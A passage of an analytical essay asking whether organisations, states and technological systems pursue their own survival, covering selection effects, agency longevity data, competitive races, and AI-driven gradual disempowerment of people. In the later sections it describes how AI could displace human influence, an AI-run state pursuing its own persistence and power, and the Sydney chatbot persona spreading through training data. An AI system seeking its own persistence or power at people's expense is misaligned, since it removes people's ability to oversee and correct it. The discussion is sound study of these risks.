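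A filter can also favour growth, even when growing faster makes an organisation more likely to close. Suppose instead that half of the organisations grow by 10 per cent a year and have a 5 per cent chance of closing each year, while the other half grow by 2 per cent and have a 2 per cent chance of closing. After 50 years, about 38 fast growers and 182 slow growers remain. But each fast grower is now 117 times its original size, while each slow grower is only 2.7 times its original size, so the fast growers make up about 90 per cent of the total size. Someone who judges an economy by its largest companies will mostly see those that grew fast, and may mistakenly conclude that all companies aim to grow.

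For an organisation's building to have the selected function of keeping it open, the building must also have made the difference to its survival. If the durable organisations also happened to be in richer towns, their buildings might have had nothing to do with their survival. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, but hardly anyone would say that a pebble's hardness has the function of preserving it, so we also need a way to exclude pebbles. The philosopher Justin Garson, who thinks that lasting can give a thing a function without any copying, does this by requiring a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Charities that compete for the same donors would meet this requirement, but the 1,000 organisations in the example would not, because each closes or survives regardless of the others.

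Even a genuine selected function would not be a control goal. For example, an organisation that owns its building may outlast its rivals but still do nothing when its income falls.

### Lewontin's conditions

Copying makes selection much more powerful. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out what it requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
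- Effect on survival or reproduction: some kinds do better than others in a given environment.
- Inheritance: if parents do well, their offspring tend to do well too.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes Lewontin's summary of these conditions as perhaps the most commonly cited, though he offers two new versions. Lewontin's summary appeals to social theorists because it doesn't mention genes. Lewontin says that offspring could inherit through culture, and that the conditions apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its advantages.

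Selection can also occur without a struggle over scarce resources. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria that grow in more food than they can use. If one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, after ten hours the faster strain will have doubled ten more times than the slower one and will outnumber it by about 1,000 to 1.

Here is how the conditions apply to five kinds of system:

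| System | Variation | Effect on survival or spread | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Yes | Yes | Partial: founders and rivals copy some practices |
| States | Yes | Yes, though powerful neighbours and luck matter too | Weak: new states borrow some laws and offices |
| Cultural norms | Yes | Yes: some spread and others die out | Often strong: children and newcomers learn them |
| Global society | No: there is only one | Nothing to compare it with | None: it has no offspring |
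| The web | Hardly any: it had a few early rivals | The web outgrew them | None for the whole |

Firms can partly inherit success, which strengthens the case that selection shapes them. The economist Steven Klepper found that in the early American car industry, companies founded by people who had left a leading car maker tended to do better than other newcomers. But imitators often copy what they can see and miss what mattered, and a firm may change its methods several times under one chief executive, so its successors may not inherit the practice that made it last.

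What is copied also matters. Philosophers distinguish things that make copies of themselves from "interactors", which interact with their environment as wholes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). In a restaurant chain, managers copy the handbook from branch to branch, while each restaurant attracts customers or goes bankrupt. On the web, designers copy page layouts, programmers copy code, and individual sites succeed or fail, but nothing comparable happens to the web as a whole.

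Norms meet the conditions best, but selection may favour a norm that does nothing for the people who follow it. People will copy a chain letter more often if it threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. The threat's selected function is to spread the letter, and the people who copy it pay for postage and gain nothing.

One of the web's early competitors, a menu system called Gopher developed at the University of Minnesota, was more popular at first. In 1993 the university announced that it would charge some users for its server software, while CERN, the physics laboratory where Berners-Lee worked, put the web's software in the public domain. Many people then chose the web. The decisions of these two institutions explain much of the result. A single contest between a few systems can produce a winner, but it can't gradually develop traits that help a system survive.

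Lewontin's examples suggest that selection among the parts of a system can work against the whole, so it is no reason to expect the whole to seek survival. Cancer cells divide faster than normal cells and crowd them out, which eventually kills the body. In one mould that Lewontin describes, an abnormal particle multiplies faster than the normal version inside the cells, but a mould that has only the abnormal version dies. A defender of the systems-centric view might argue that selection among the sites, firms and formats that make up the web is enough to make the web seek survival. But an app that keeps its users from following links may likewise beat its rivals and leave less of a web behind.

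### Selection among groups

Selection among whole societies would be a better reason. In *Solving the puzzle of human cooperation*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, observe that even the simplest societies seem like "complex machines designed for growth and survival". They explain this by cultural group selection. People tend to copy the majority and punish those who don't conform, so each group stays fairly uniform and different from its neighbours. Groups whose norms help them cooperate then win more wars, attract more migrants and are imitated more. A defeated group's norms can disappear without its members dying, because they can join other groups and adopt their customs.

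An experiment with hens shows that selection among groups can work. Breeders who pick the hens that lay the most eggs often end up with bullies, which lay well by injuring their cage-mates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead bred from whole cages that had laid well. Within a few generations, far fewer birds died and egg production had more than doubled. But Muir made new groups out of successful ones, and human groups rarely reproduce so directly. The psychologist Steven Pinker also objects that what people call group selection is often just one group growing larger.

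Another difficulty is that selection by extinction is slow. Boyd, Richerson and Joseph Soltis used records of how often local groups in New Guinea had died out to estimate that a single norm that helped a group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Imitation of successful neighbours could be faster, but the estimate makes selection by extinction a poor explanation for anything the web has done.

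Boyd and Richerson also found that punishment can keep almost any norm going, including a harmful one. Gentlemen in many countries fought duels for centuries because a man who refused lost his reputation. So we can't assume that an old custom has lasted because it helped its society, and to find out we have to compare societies with and without the custom.

Where such a comparison succeeds, a norm may have the selected function of keeping a society going. But cultural group selection needs many rival societies, so it would stop if the world merged into the single superorganism that Heylighen hoped for.

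### Selection by persistence alone

In 1981 W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist at Dalhousie University in Canada, criticised the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things keep the Earth fit for life. He argued that natural selection couldn't have produced such a system, because there had never been a population of Earths that competed and left offspring. In 2014 he reconsidered and suggested that survival might count as a form of selection even without reproduction. A system that happens to last also has more time to acquire further features that help it last.

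Doolittle later added an idea that suits institutions well, "it's the song, not the singer". Bacteria of many species keep nitrogen moving between the air and the soil. If one species dies out, another may take over its step. The cycle outlasts the species that perform it, as a song outlasts its singers, and its existence gives organisms a way to live by carrying out its steps. A parliament continues in much the same way. When members retire, their empty seats attract new candidates.

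The main objection is that persistence alone is very unlikely to produce anything complicated. Suppose surviving hard times requires two changes, each of which arises by chance in one system in a thousand. If systems can copy themselves, the first to get one change can leave a thousand descendants, one of which will probably get the other. Without copying, both changes have to arise in the same system, which will happen in about one in a million. And Doolittle's proposal was meant for cases such as the Earth, where there is only one system.

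Institutions can partly escape this objection because people don't have to wait for lucky accidents. A parliament that nearly collapses in one crisis may pass new rules before the next. The improvement then comes from people who foresaw a danger and wanted to avoid it, rather than from selection.

### Races that nobody wants

Competition can also push organisations towards growth without selecting among them, because each responds to what its rivals do. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander argues that competition presses rivals to give up whatever doesn't help them win. If one gains an advantage by sacrificing something they all value, the others must do the same or lose to it. Once they all have, they are worse off and none is further ahead than before. Alexander names the process after Moloch, a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children.

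One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 identical fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. If nobody filters the waste, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everybody uses one, they all earn $700. If *k* farms have switched off their filters, a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars and a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k*. Whatever the others do, an owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses $1 from the extra pollution. The owners switch off their filters one after another until they all earn nothing.

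The polluted state resembles a control goal of the lake or the market. If somebody forced 100 owners to run their filters for a month, the owners would switch them off again as soon as they could, and the lake would return to its polluted state. Of the examples so far, this is the closest to a system that restores a state against the wishes of everyone in it.

The competition between the farms fails James's test for having a goal. Suppose the government fines each farm $400 a month for not filtering. The owners switch their filters on, and nothing looks for another way to keep the lake dirty. Some owners may hide their waste from inspectors, but they do so to save money and would have no reason to if filters were free. Without the fine, the lake returns to its polluted state as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, and the fine changes the shape of the bowl. Competition need not have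 a goal of its own, because its direction comes from the competitors' aims and the rewards on offer. If the cleanest farm won a large enough prize, the same competition would clean the lake. Alexander largely agrees, and thinks that picturing such a system as an agent makes it easier to see how far it is from being one.

The blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95 per cent selfish. In the lake example, whether it improves depends on what the percentage means. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the 999 other owners $1 each. If he values a neighbour's dollar at five cents of his own, he weighs $299 against about $50 and still switches it off. He would need to value it at about 30 cents or more to keep the filter on.

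A better reason for hope is that people can change the rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, fought over the best places to fish until they began to draw lots for them and take turns. Where nobody can agree on or enforce such rules, Alexander's argument is strong. It would apply to copied minds competing for work as well as to farms. But it predicts that rivals will sacrifice their values, not that the system they belong to will preserve itself.

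### Do government agencies live for ever?

One way to check the filter is to look at records of how long organisations last. If organisations differ in durability and each one's risk of closing stays the same throughout its life, the average closure rate must fall with age, as it does in the table.

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) examined US government agencies' reputation for immortality by comparing the agencies in the executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15 per cent, had gone. But an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 was on neither list, so the comparison missed many of the shortest-lived agencies. According to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010), Kaufman readily admitted that his selection favoured continuity.

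Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the problem by following every agency listed in the *United States Government Manual* that opened between 1946 and 1997, excluding some types, such as advisory bodies. He counted 426 agencies, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997. He gives this share as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, which is the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

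Politics had a large effect on which agencies closed. An agency's risk of closing was about 67 per cent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created, and about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and the House of Representatives. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to close as those created by executive order. These results make sense if agencies last while powerful people want them and close when the agencies' opponents gain enough power to close them.

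Selection may still operate alongside these decisions. Politicians sometimes protect a new agency from their successors by placing it outside the existing departments or giving its heads fixed terms, and such agencies tend to last longer. Lewis worried in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) that presidents would face a growing number of agencies they could hardly control. This could happen even if no agency sought independence, because agencies without these protections would close sooner.

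Boin and colleagues found the pattern the filter predicts in a smaller group, the 63 federal organisations created between 1933 and 1936 under President Roosevelt's New Deal. Just over half lasted 12 years or less. After about 20 years, closures became much rarer, and 16 still existed in 2007.

But the eight organisations created to provide emergency relief lasted only about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest, and closed after the emergency ended. Most of the New Deal closures happened while Democrats, who had created these organisations, still held the presidency and Congress. So organisations don't always outlive their purpose, and their founders may be the ones who close them.

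An agency's work often outlasts the agency. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining tasks. The commission did not survive as an organisation, but its activity continued, like Doolittle's song.

### Companies and states

Companies show less sign of a filter than agencies do. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company's life from its first reported sales in their database to its last. About half of the companies disappeared within ten years, or roughly 7 per cent a year. The rate was much the same at every age and in every line of business.

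This result is approximate. Slightly fewer companies than expected disappeared in their first few years, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors. Hardly any disappeared from the early decades of the database, probably because its compilers had left out companies that failed, but the results from 1975 onwards were similar to the overall result. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 British companies survived for 70 years after 1948. If half had disappeared every ten years, about 12 would have been left, so the two sets of figures roughly agree.

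A constant death rate counts against the idea that selection leaves companies that are ever better at surviving. Perhaps listed companies differ little in durability, so selection has little effect. Or perhaps they do differ, but the survivors become rigid or out of date as they age, and the two effects cancel out. Daepp and colleagues did find that companies that were larger when they entered the database tended to last longer. They also suspect that there are more very old companies than a constant death rate would produce. At that rate, hardly any company should reach 200, yet the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, lasted until 2006.

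Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of company disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for 8 per cent. Directors often recommend a takeover because the buyer offers shareholders a good price. It would be surprising for so many companies to end this way if they had a strong goal of remaining separate organisations. If a company that is absorbed by its buyer still counts as surviving, it is hard to say what would be evidence against a goal of survival.

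States seem to become more fragile with age, at least at first. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states from the past five thousand years. They used the list that Kemp describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, with a second database as a check. The risk that a state would end rose for about two centuries and then levelled off, so a few lasted much longer. By comparison, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). An earlier study of 42 empires, mentioned on the website Resilience, found no effect of age, but a change in risk would be easy to miss with so few cases.

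A filter alone can't produce a rising risk, because it removes the fragile states first, so individual states must have been getting weaker faster than the filter removed the weak ones. This counts against the idea that a state that has survived for a century has become good at surviving. It doesn't show that states had no control goals, since a human body regulates its temperature and blood until it dies, and still ages.

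### Whose wish to survive?

When an organisation does try to stay open, the people in it often have their own reasons for keeping it going. The sociologist Robert Michels gave an early account of this in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing largely on his experience of German socialists. Their party needed full-time officials to win elections. The officials came to depend on the party for their income and standing, and avoided any radical step that might lead the government to ban it. Preserving the party, which had been a means to socialism, became an end in itself, a change known as goal displacement.

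The polio foundation is the best-known case. The sociologist David Sills interviewed its volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957), after the vaccine had arrived but before the foundation announced its new cause. He expected it to find one, partly because many volunteers already thought of it as more than a campaign against polio. Sills called the change a succession of goals because the foundation had largely achieved its old goal before it took up another. His interviews also show that keeping a paid job is only one possible motive for keeping the foundation going. Local volunteers had no salaries to protect, but many enjoyed the work and were proud of what they had done.

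Organisations sometimes fail even when their leaders want them to continue. In the 1930s the Townsend movement campaigned for a pension of $200 a month for older Americans. As Social Security and wartime prosperity drew its supporters away, its leaders turned to social clubs and sold vitamins under the Townsend name, but the movement still withered. If we study only organisations that found a new purpose, as the polio foundation did, we will overestimate how much goal displacement helps organisations survive.

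Closures of government agencies, like takeover payments to executives, offer a way to distinguish an organisation's drive to survive from its managers' interests. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress targeted several scientific agencies. It abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of the staff moved to the US Geological Survey. If officials resist closure mainly to protect their careers, they should resist much less when they expect a transfer than when they expect dismissal.

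## Whether large systems will go on needing people

A government agency can't run without staff, and a company can't sell anything without buyers. Under Haff's rule of provision, the technosphere likewise has to keep its human parts well enough to work. This dependence protects people only partly, because a society can need many workers without needing any of them to be healthy or free.

### What farming did to farmers

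In *The economic origins of ultrasociality*, Gowdy and Krall (2015) compare human farming societies with those of insects that grow their own food, such as leafcutter ants, which cultivate fungus. They argue that both came to dominate their surroundings for economic reasons. Groups that managed their food supply, divided up the work and gained from larger numbers outgrew groups that didn't, but the individuals in the faster-growing groups lost autonomy.

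Farming populations kept growing even though many early farmers also seem to have been less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around 1150, George Armelagos and his colleagues compared the skeletons of farmers with earlier ones. The farmers had nearly 50 per cent more defects in their tooth enamel, a sign of malnutrition in childhood, and about three times as many bone lesions from infection.

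Suppose a valley can feed 100 people who hunt and gather, or 1,000 who farm and eat worse. If the two groups fight over the valley, the farmers will probably win because there are more of them. Once 1,000 people live there, they can't go back to foraging unless 900 of them leave or starve. Farming can spread this way even if nobody prefers the life and no society aims to grow.

Critics have questioned both the evidence and the explanation. The anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues pointed out in 1992 that damaged bones can be a sign of strength, because a disease that kills quickly leaves no mark on the skeleton. Some of the farmers with lesions may have survived illnesses that killed foragers. Health also didn't decline everywhere. The skeletons of early rice farmers in Thailand, for example, show no clear decline.

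Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard think that Gowdy and Krall's evidence fits a "biological market" better than selection among groups. In such a market, individuals choose whom to cooperate with and compete to be chosen. If this is right, people may have joined large societies, and accepted some loss of autonomy, because they did better there. Both explanations could be true at different times. A family might move to a village for its trade and company, and their great-grandchildren might be unable to leave.

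Farmers kept some bargaining power because landowners needed them. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, and workers became scarce. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the following century. A cheap and almost unlimited supply of substitute workers would push wages down.

### An economy with less use for workers

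Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could become such a supply. They describe two ways large systems stay responsive to people. People steer the systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when nobody is trying to use it. The researchers suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

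The economy depends on people both as workers and as customers. A shop sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of it for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and spend less, and producers would have less reason to make what people want.

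Large systems still needed people after earlier machines arrived, because those machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over that kind of judgement too. A firm that kept a person in charge of every decision would then be slower and more expensive than its rivals. AI workers are also easy to copy, and employers pay no social security contributions for them. If students and companies expect AI to take over a skill, they will invest less in learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people will be another reason to use AI.

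This might look like good news for a while. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. People could also lose influence while getting richer, which the researchers call relative disempowerment. If people's spending doubles from 70 to 140 while the economy grows from 100 to 2,000, they live better than before, but their share of spending falls from 70 per cent to 7, and most of the economy serves other purposes, such as building more computers. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford what they need because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

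Employers can't yet do without people, even in programming. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) concludes that AI-written software is still uneven and depends heavily on people to check and maintain it.

### Ideas and governments

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and habits that compete to spread. An idea can spread at the expense of the people who hold it, as a chain letter does, but one that harms them too much tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members gave up sex, numbered several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century and are now down to a handful. Harmful ideas would be less likely to die out this way if AI systems could store them and pass them on without people. AI systems could also test thousands of versions of a message and find the most persuasive one long before people had learned to distrust it.

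The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make a model from another company behave like Sydney. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating. The case shows that a model can be one of an idea's hosts, but it falls far short of showing that a culture can run without people.

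Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, members of the elite Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government with autonomous weapons wouldn't need to worry about soldiers refusing orders. It could also use AI surveillance to stop a protest before it began.

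Countries that live on oil partly show how a government might treat its citizens if it didn't need their taxes. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their rulers have spent heavily on schools, hospitals and public jobs while granting few political rights, which shows that rulers with their own income can be generous without being accountable.

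Even this pattern has exceptions. Norway struck oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government still depended on them.

### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues describe how using one of these systems to correct another can shift the burden from one to the other. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy coffee again, but the government no longer depends on their taxes. If its leaders later cancel an election, citizens can't threaten to withhold taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more control over what they read.

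Influence also spreads from one system to another. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their profits to lobby against limits on automation, and earn more as a result.

People could lose their influence even if no economy or state wanted to be rid of them. As in Alexander's account of competition, managers, officials and customers only have to respond to the incentives in front of them. The AI systems don't need hidden plans either, since each could do exactly what its owner asked. The argument is therefore a better reason to worry about large systems than Haff's or Kelly's, because it holds even if no such system has a goal. For the same reason, it gives little support to the claim that systems act for their own survival. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest that an AI-run state might come to pursue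 its own persistence and power, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would correct them. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

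He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised resistance. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact often didn't last, and the screenwriters had power because the studios still needed scripts. A strike works by withholding labour, so it works best before AI can replace the strikers. People who want lasting protection would have to win it while employers and governments still depend on them. Differences between countries might not help for long either, since those that used AI more freely could become richer and stronger than the rest.

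*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, takes a more relaxed view, pointing out that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its gains. Retired people show how much votes can achieve. They do little paid work, yet the United States spends more on Social Security than on its armed forces. But pensioners also have the support of workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and they rely on human officials to carry out what voters decide. If AI systems drafted the laws and ran the ministries and the police, people would need a way to make sure that elections still changed what those systems did.

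People could also live on what they own. If everybody held shares in AI companies, even a small holding might become valuable as the economy grew. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep some small rent forever, though he thought they would be very vulnerable. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which started out strong but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Many of those families stayed rich, however, so the comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

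*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether handing decisions to AI would be so bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that shared their aims might serve them better than they serve themselves. The post puts the risk from gradual disempowerment at about a tenth of that from extreme concentration of power or from misaligned AI, though this is only a guess. Much depends on whose aims the AI shares, because a company's or state's AI could perfectly serve its organisation's aims while the organisation drifted away from what most people want.

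People can delegate decisions without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that they routinely do so while keeping ways to change the rules. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. This standard is useful because it focuses attention on whether a change can be undone. A hospital that replaces its junior doctors with AI can hire new ones next year, but after thirty years it may have no senior doctors left to train them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns of this kind of loss.

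So it is reasonable to deal with problems as they emerge, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, only while people can still recognise the problems and do the work of solving them. People may have some warning before they lose that ability. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that they will compete first with other people who use AI assistants, and only later with AI systems that work alone.

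### Immortality through integration

If human brains are too slow to compete with machines, people might keep up by uploading themselves to something faster. Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn, who later worked with Heylighen, thought people could live forever this way, but as parts of something larger.

In Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989), Turchin and Joslyn described evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which separate systems join under a new level of control. Cells joined to form animals, and people to form societies. They predicted that some people would next connect their nervous systems directly and become "human super-beings". Because they regarded a person as a form of organisation that could survive a change of material, they thought members of a super-being need never die.

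They also thought human death no longer served a purpose in evolution. Natural selection works on genes through the bodies they build, and old bodies have to die to make room for new ones. Cultural evolution works on ideas that arise in people's brains, so every death removes a source of new ideas. This is a weak guarantee of immortality, because it gives a reason to keep people alive only as sources of ideas. If machines became better at having ideas, the same reasoning would favor keeping the machines instead.

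Turchin and Joslyn insisted that joining must be voluntary and expected only a small part of humanity to do it. The others would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete, so the choice is less free than it sounds. A later version by Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin (1993) drops the sentence about competing and calls the cosmos an "arena" instead of a "battlefield", but keeps the word "plankton". Bendle (2002) criticises posthumanist thought more generally for crediting a global information system with the salvation and eternal life that religions used to promise.

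The manifesto admits that integration and freedom conflict, and takes its solution from biology. Cells in an animal still feed and divide, which keeps the animal alive. But they divide only when the body's signals allow it, and a cell that divides without those signals can start a cancer. Billions of cells also die every day for the good of the whole. For people to keep their freedom in a super-being, it would have to treat them much better than a body treats its cells.

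### Emulations for hire

The economist Robin Hanson imagined uploads, which he calls emulations or "ems", competing for work in an ordinary market. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, sets out the core of the argument, which Hanson had been developing since 1994. Suppose an emulated engineer earns $50 an hour and runs on a computer that costs $1 an hour to rent. Somebody can make a profit of $49 an hour by running another copy. As people add copies, wages fall and computer rents rise, until an emulation earns just enough to rent its computer.

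The number of human workers grows slowly, partly because people take many years to raise and train. Bostrom thinks that a population of uploads, or human minds running as software, could double within days (*The Future of Human Evolution*, 2004). If it doubled every week, one upload would become more than four quadrillion in a year. No economy could grow fast enough to keep them all well paid, and a government that promised each of them a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

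The conclusion depends on the freedom to copy. If a law limited the number of copies, wages could stay high, as they do in professions that restrict entry. Such a law would need strict enforcement, because even one skilled person willing to make unlimited copies could fill the market.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described the result in detail. Kulveit and colleagues summarise it as a population consisting mostly of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people, working too fast for anyone with a biological brain to compete. The economy would still run on human minds, but it would not need most of the humans who had lived before. A copy would also depend on the market more than a worker does now, because it would stop running if it couldn't pay the rent for its computer, whereas a worker who loses a job still has a body. A copy that owned its computer and power supply would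 be much freer, so the effect of uploading depends heavily on who owns the machines.

Such lives might not be miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against assuming that emulations would hate a life of constant work just because the reader would. Employers might choose to copy people who loved their jobs.

### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman's own argument begins where Hanson's market ends. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, and thinks that competition would favour such groups. The argument has several steps, and each needs something to be true:

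| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Emulations can do nearly every job | Emulation works well, and other kinds of AI haven't already taken the jobs |
| Employers copy a worker at her best, give the copy one short task and then delete it | Copying is cheap, and the copies and the law accept deletion |
| Trainers try out methods on millions of copies and keep only the best results | Many of the improvements suit one particular mind and are hard to transfer |
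| Copies with tested loyalties cooperate without relying on courts | Deletion comes before their values drift apart |
| These groups outbid other emulations for computers | Wages are already close to the cost of staying alive |
| Countries that ban such groups fall behind | No world authority can enforce the ban |

Suppose a programmer completes ten units of work in her best hour but averages four an hour over a day that includes sleep. Emulations copied from her at the start of that hour, and run only for that hour, would do two and a half times as much work on the same computer as one that lived through the whole day. Even a much smaller gain could price other emulations out. If most emulations earn $1 an hour and pay $1 an hour for their computers, a group that is 10 per cent more productive can offer up to $1.10, which the others can't afford.

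Consent to deletion is the most doubtful step. Shulman suggests that someone who shared Parfit's view of survival might think of deletion as losing the memory of one day, provided that a copy from the night before carried on. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for her country. Shulman takes the philosophers' survey about teleporters as a sign that some people accept a broad view of survival, though he notes that it asked only about a later version of oneself, not a separate copy. A copy that agreed in the morning might feel differently by the evening. But a few willing people would be enough if others could copy them without limit.

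The same willingness would matter in war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to the counterattack. Individuals who care about their own lives would be appalled by the prospect, but a superorganism could rebuild its computers and restore the missing copies. Shulman also sees possible benefits. Teams of copies with known and stable loyalties could inspect each other's countries and enforce treaties, though they could also staff a permanent dictatorship.

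These groups would be more like an ant colony than anything Heylighen describes is, because their members would have almost no separate interests. They would also have represented aims, which nobody has shown an ant colony to have. But an individualist could explain those aims, since every member would hold them, having started as a copy of the same person. The systems-centric and human-centric views would both be partly right about such a world, because its main actors would be collectives, but each would pursue what one person had wanted.

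### Efficiency with nobody to enjoy it

In a 2004 paper, Bostrom considers what might happen if competition went further and split minds into separate modules. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic because a specialised module does it better, then hire other modules to put its thoughts into words and make its decisions. Uploads that preferred to think for themselves would be less efficient, like people who knit their own cardigans, and would gradually lose ground to the others. The survivors might be productive combinations of modules that weren't conscious. Bostrom calls the result "an uninhabited society", however rich and complex it became.

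In a milder version, the workers are conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks. Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways to show off a mind's quality, as a peacock's tail shows off its health. He argues that uploads that copy themselves don't need to attract mates, and that an auditor could check a mind's abilities using fewer resources.

Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen. The worst case requires that a mind can be more efficient without consciousness, and nobody knows whether it can. He grants that modules might work best when adapted to one another in groups about as complex as a human mind, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. He wants to weaken people's confidence that evolution will keep producing things they value, and the outcome only has to be possible for his argument to do that.

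His remedy is a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. This could be anything from a democratic world government to a shared moral code that enforces itself. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. A single country that tried this would be outcompeted by less scrupulous rivals, but a singleton would have no rivals. For the same reason, people it mistreated would have nowhere to escape to. If AI did its work and its tax revenue came from machines, it wouldn't need the people it was protecting, and they would be safe only as long as those who controlled it wanted them to be.

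## Whether a system's goals would matter morally

Most people would see no reason to preserve Bostrom's uninhabited society for its own sake, because nobody in it would enjoy anything. So even if a society or a network had goals, people would still need a reason to help it reach them.

A thing could matter morally because it has goals that others can frustrate, because it has feelings, or because it is useful to those who have feelings. A target-seeking torpedo has a goal but can't suffer, whereas a rabbit can. A lifeboat has neither goals nor feelings, but sinking one would be wrong because people might drown. These grounds can occur together, as in a guide dog.

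### Spencer's answer

Spencer concluded that the state exists for its citizens because only they can feel happiness or misery. He thought an animal's other organs rightly work for the good of its nervous system, because that is where the animal feels. A society has no such centre, and its members can't lose their own consciousness to it.

Someone can therefore accept everything Spencer and Heylighen say about society as an organism and still hold that only its members matter for their own sake. Haff, however, wants people to consider the technosphere's interests alongside their own. By Spencer's standard, he would first have to show that the technosphere can be happy or miserable, but he says its purpose doesn't imply consciousness.

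Spencer applied his standard badly when he claimed, without evidence, that labourers felt less than educated people. If moral weight depends on feeling, this claim would give labourers less moral weight. If one class had nearly all the feeling in a society, his comparison with the nervous system would even imply that everyone else should work for that class. An ethics based on feeling can therefore go badly wrong when people misjudge who feels.

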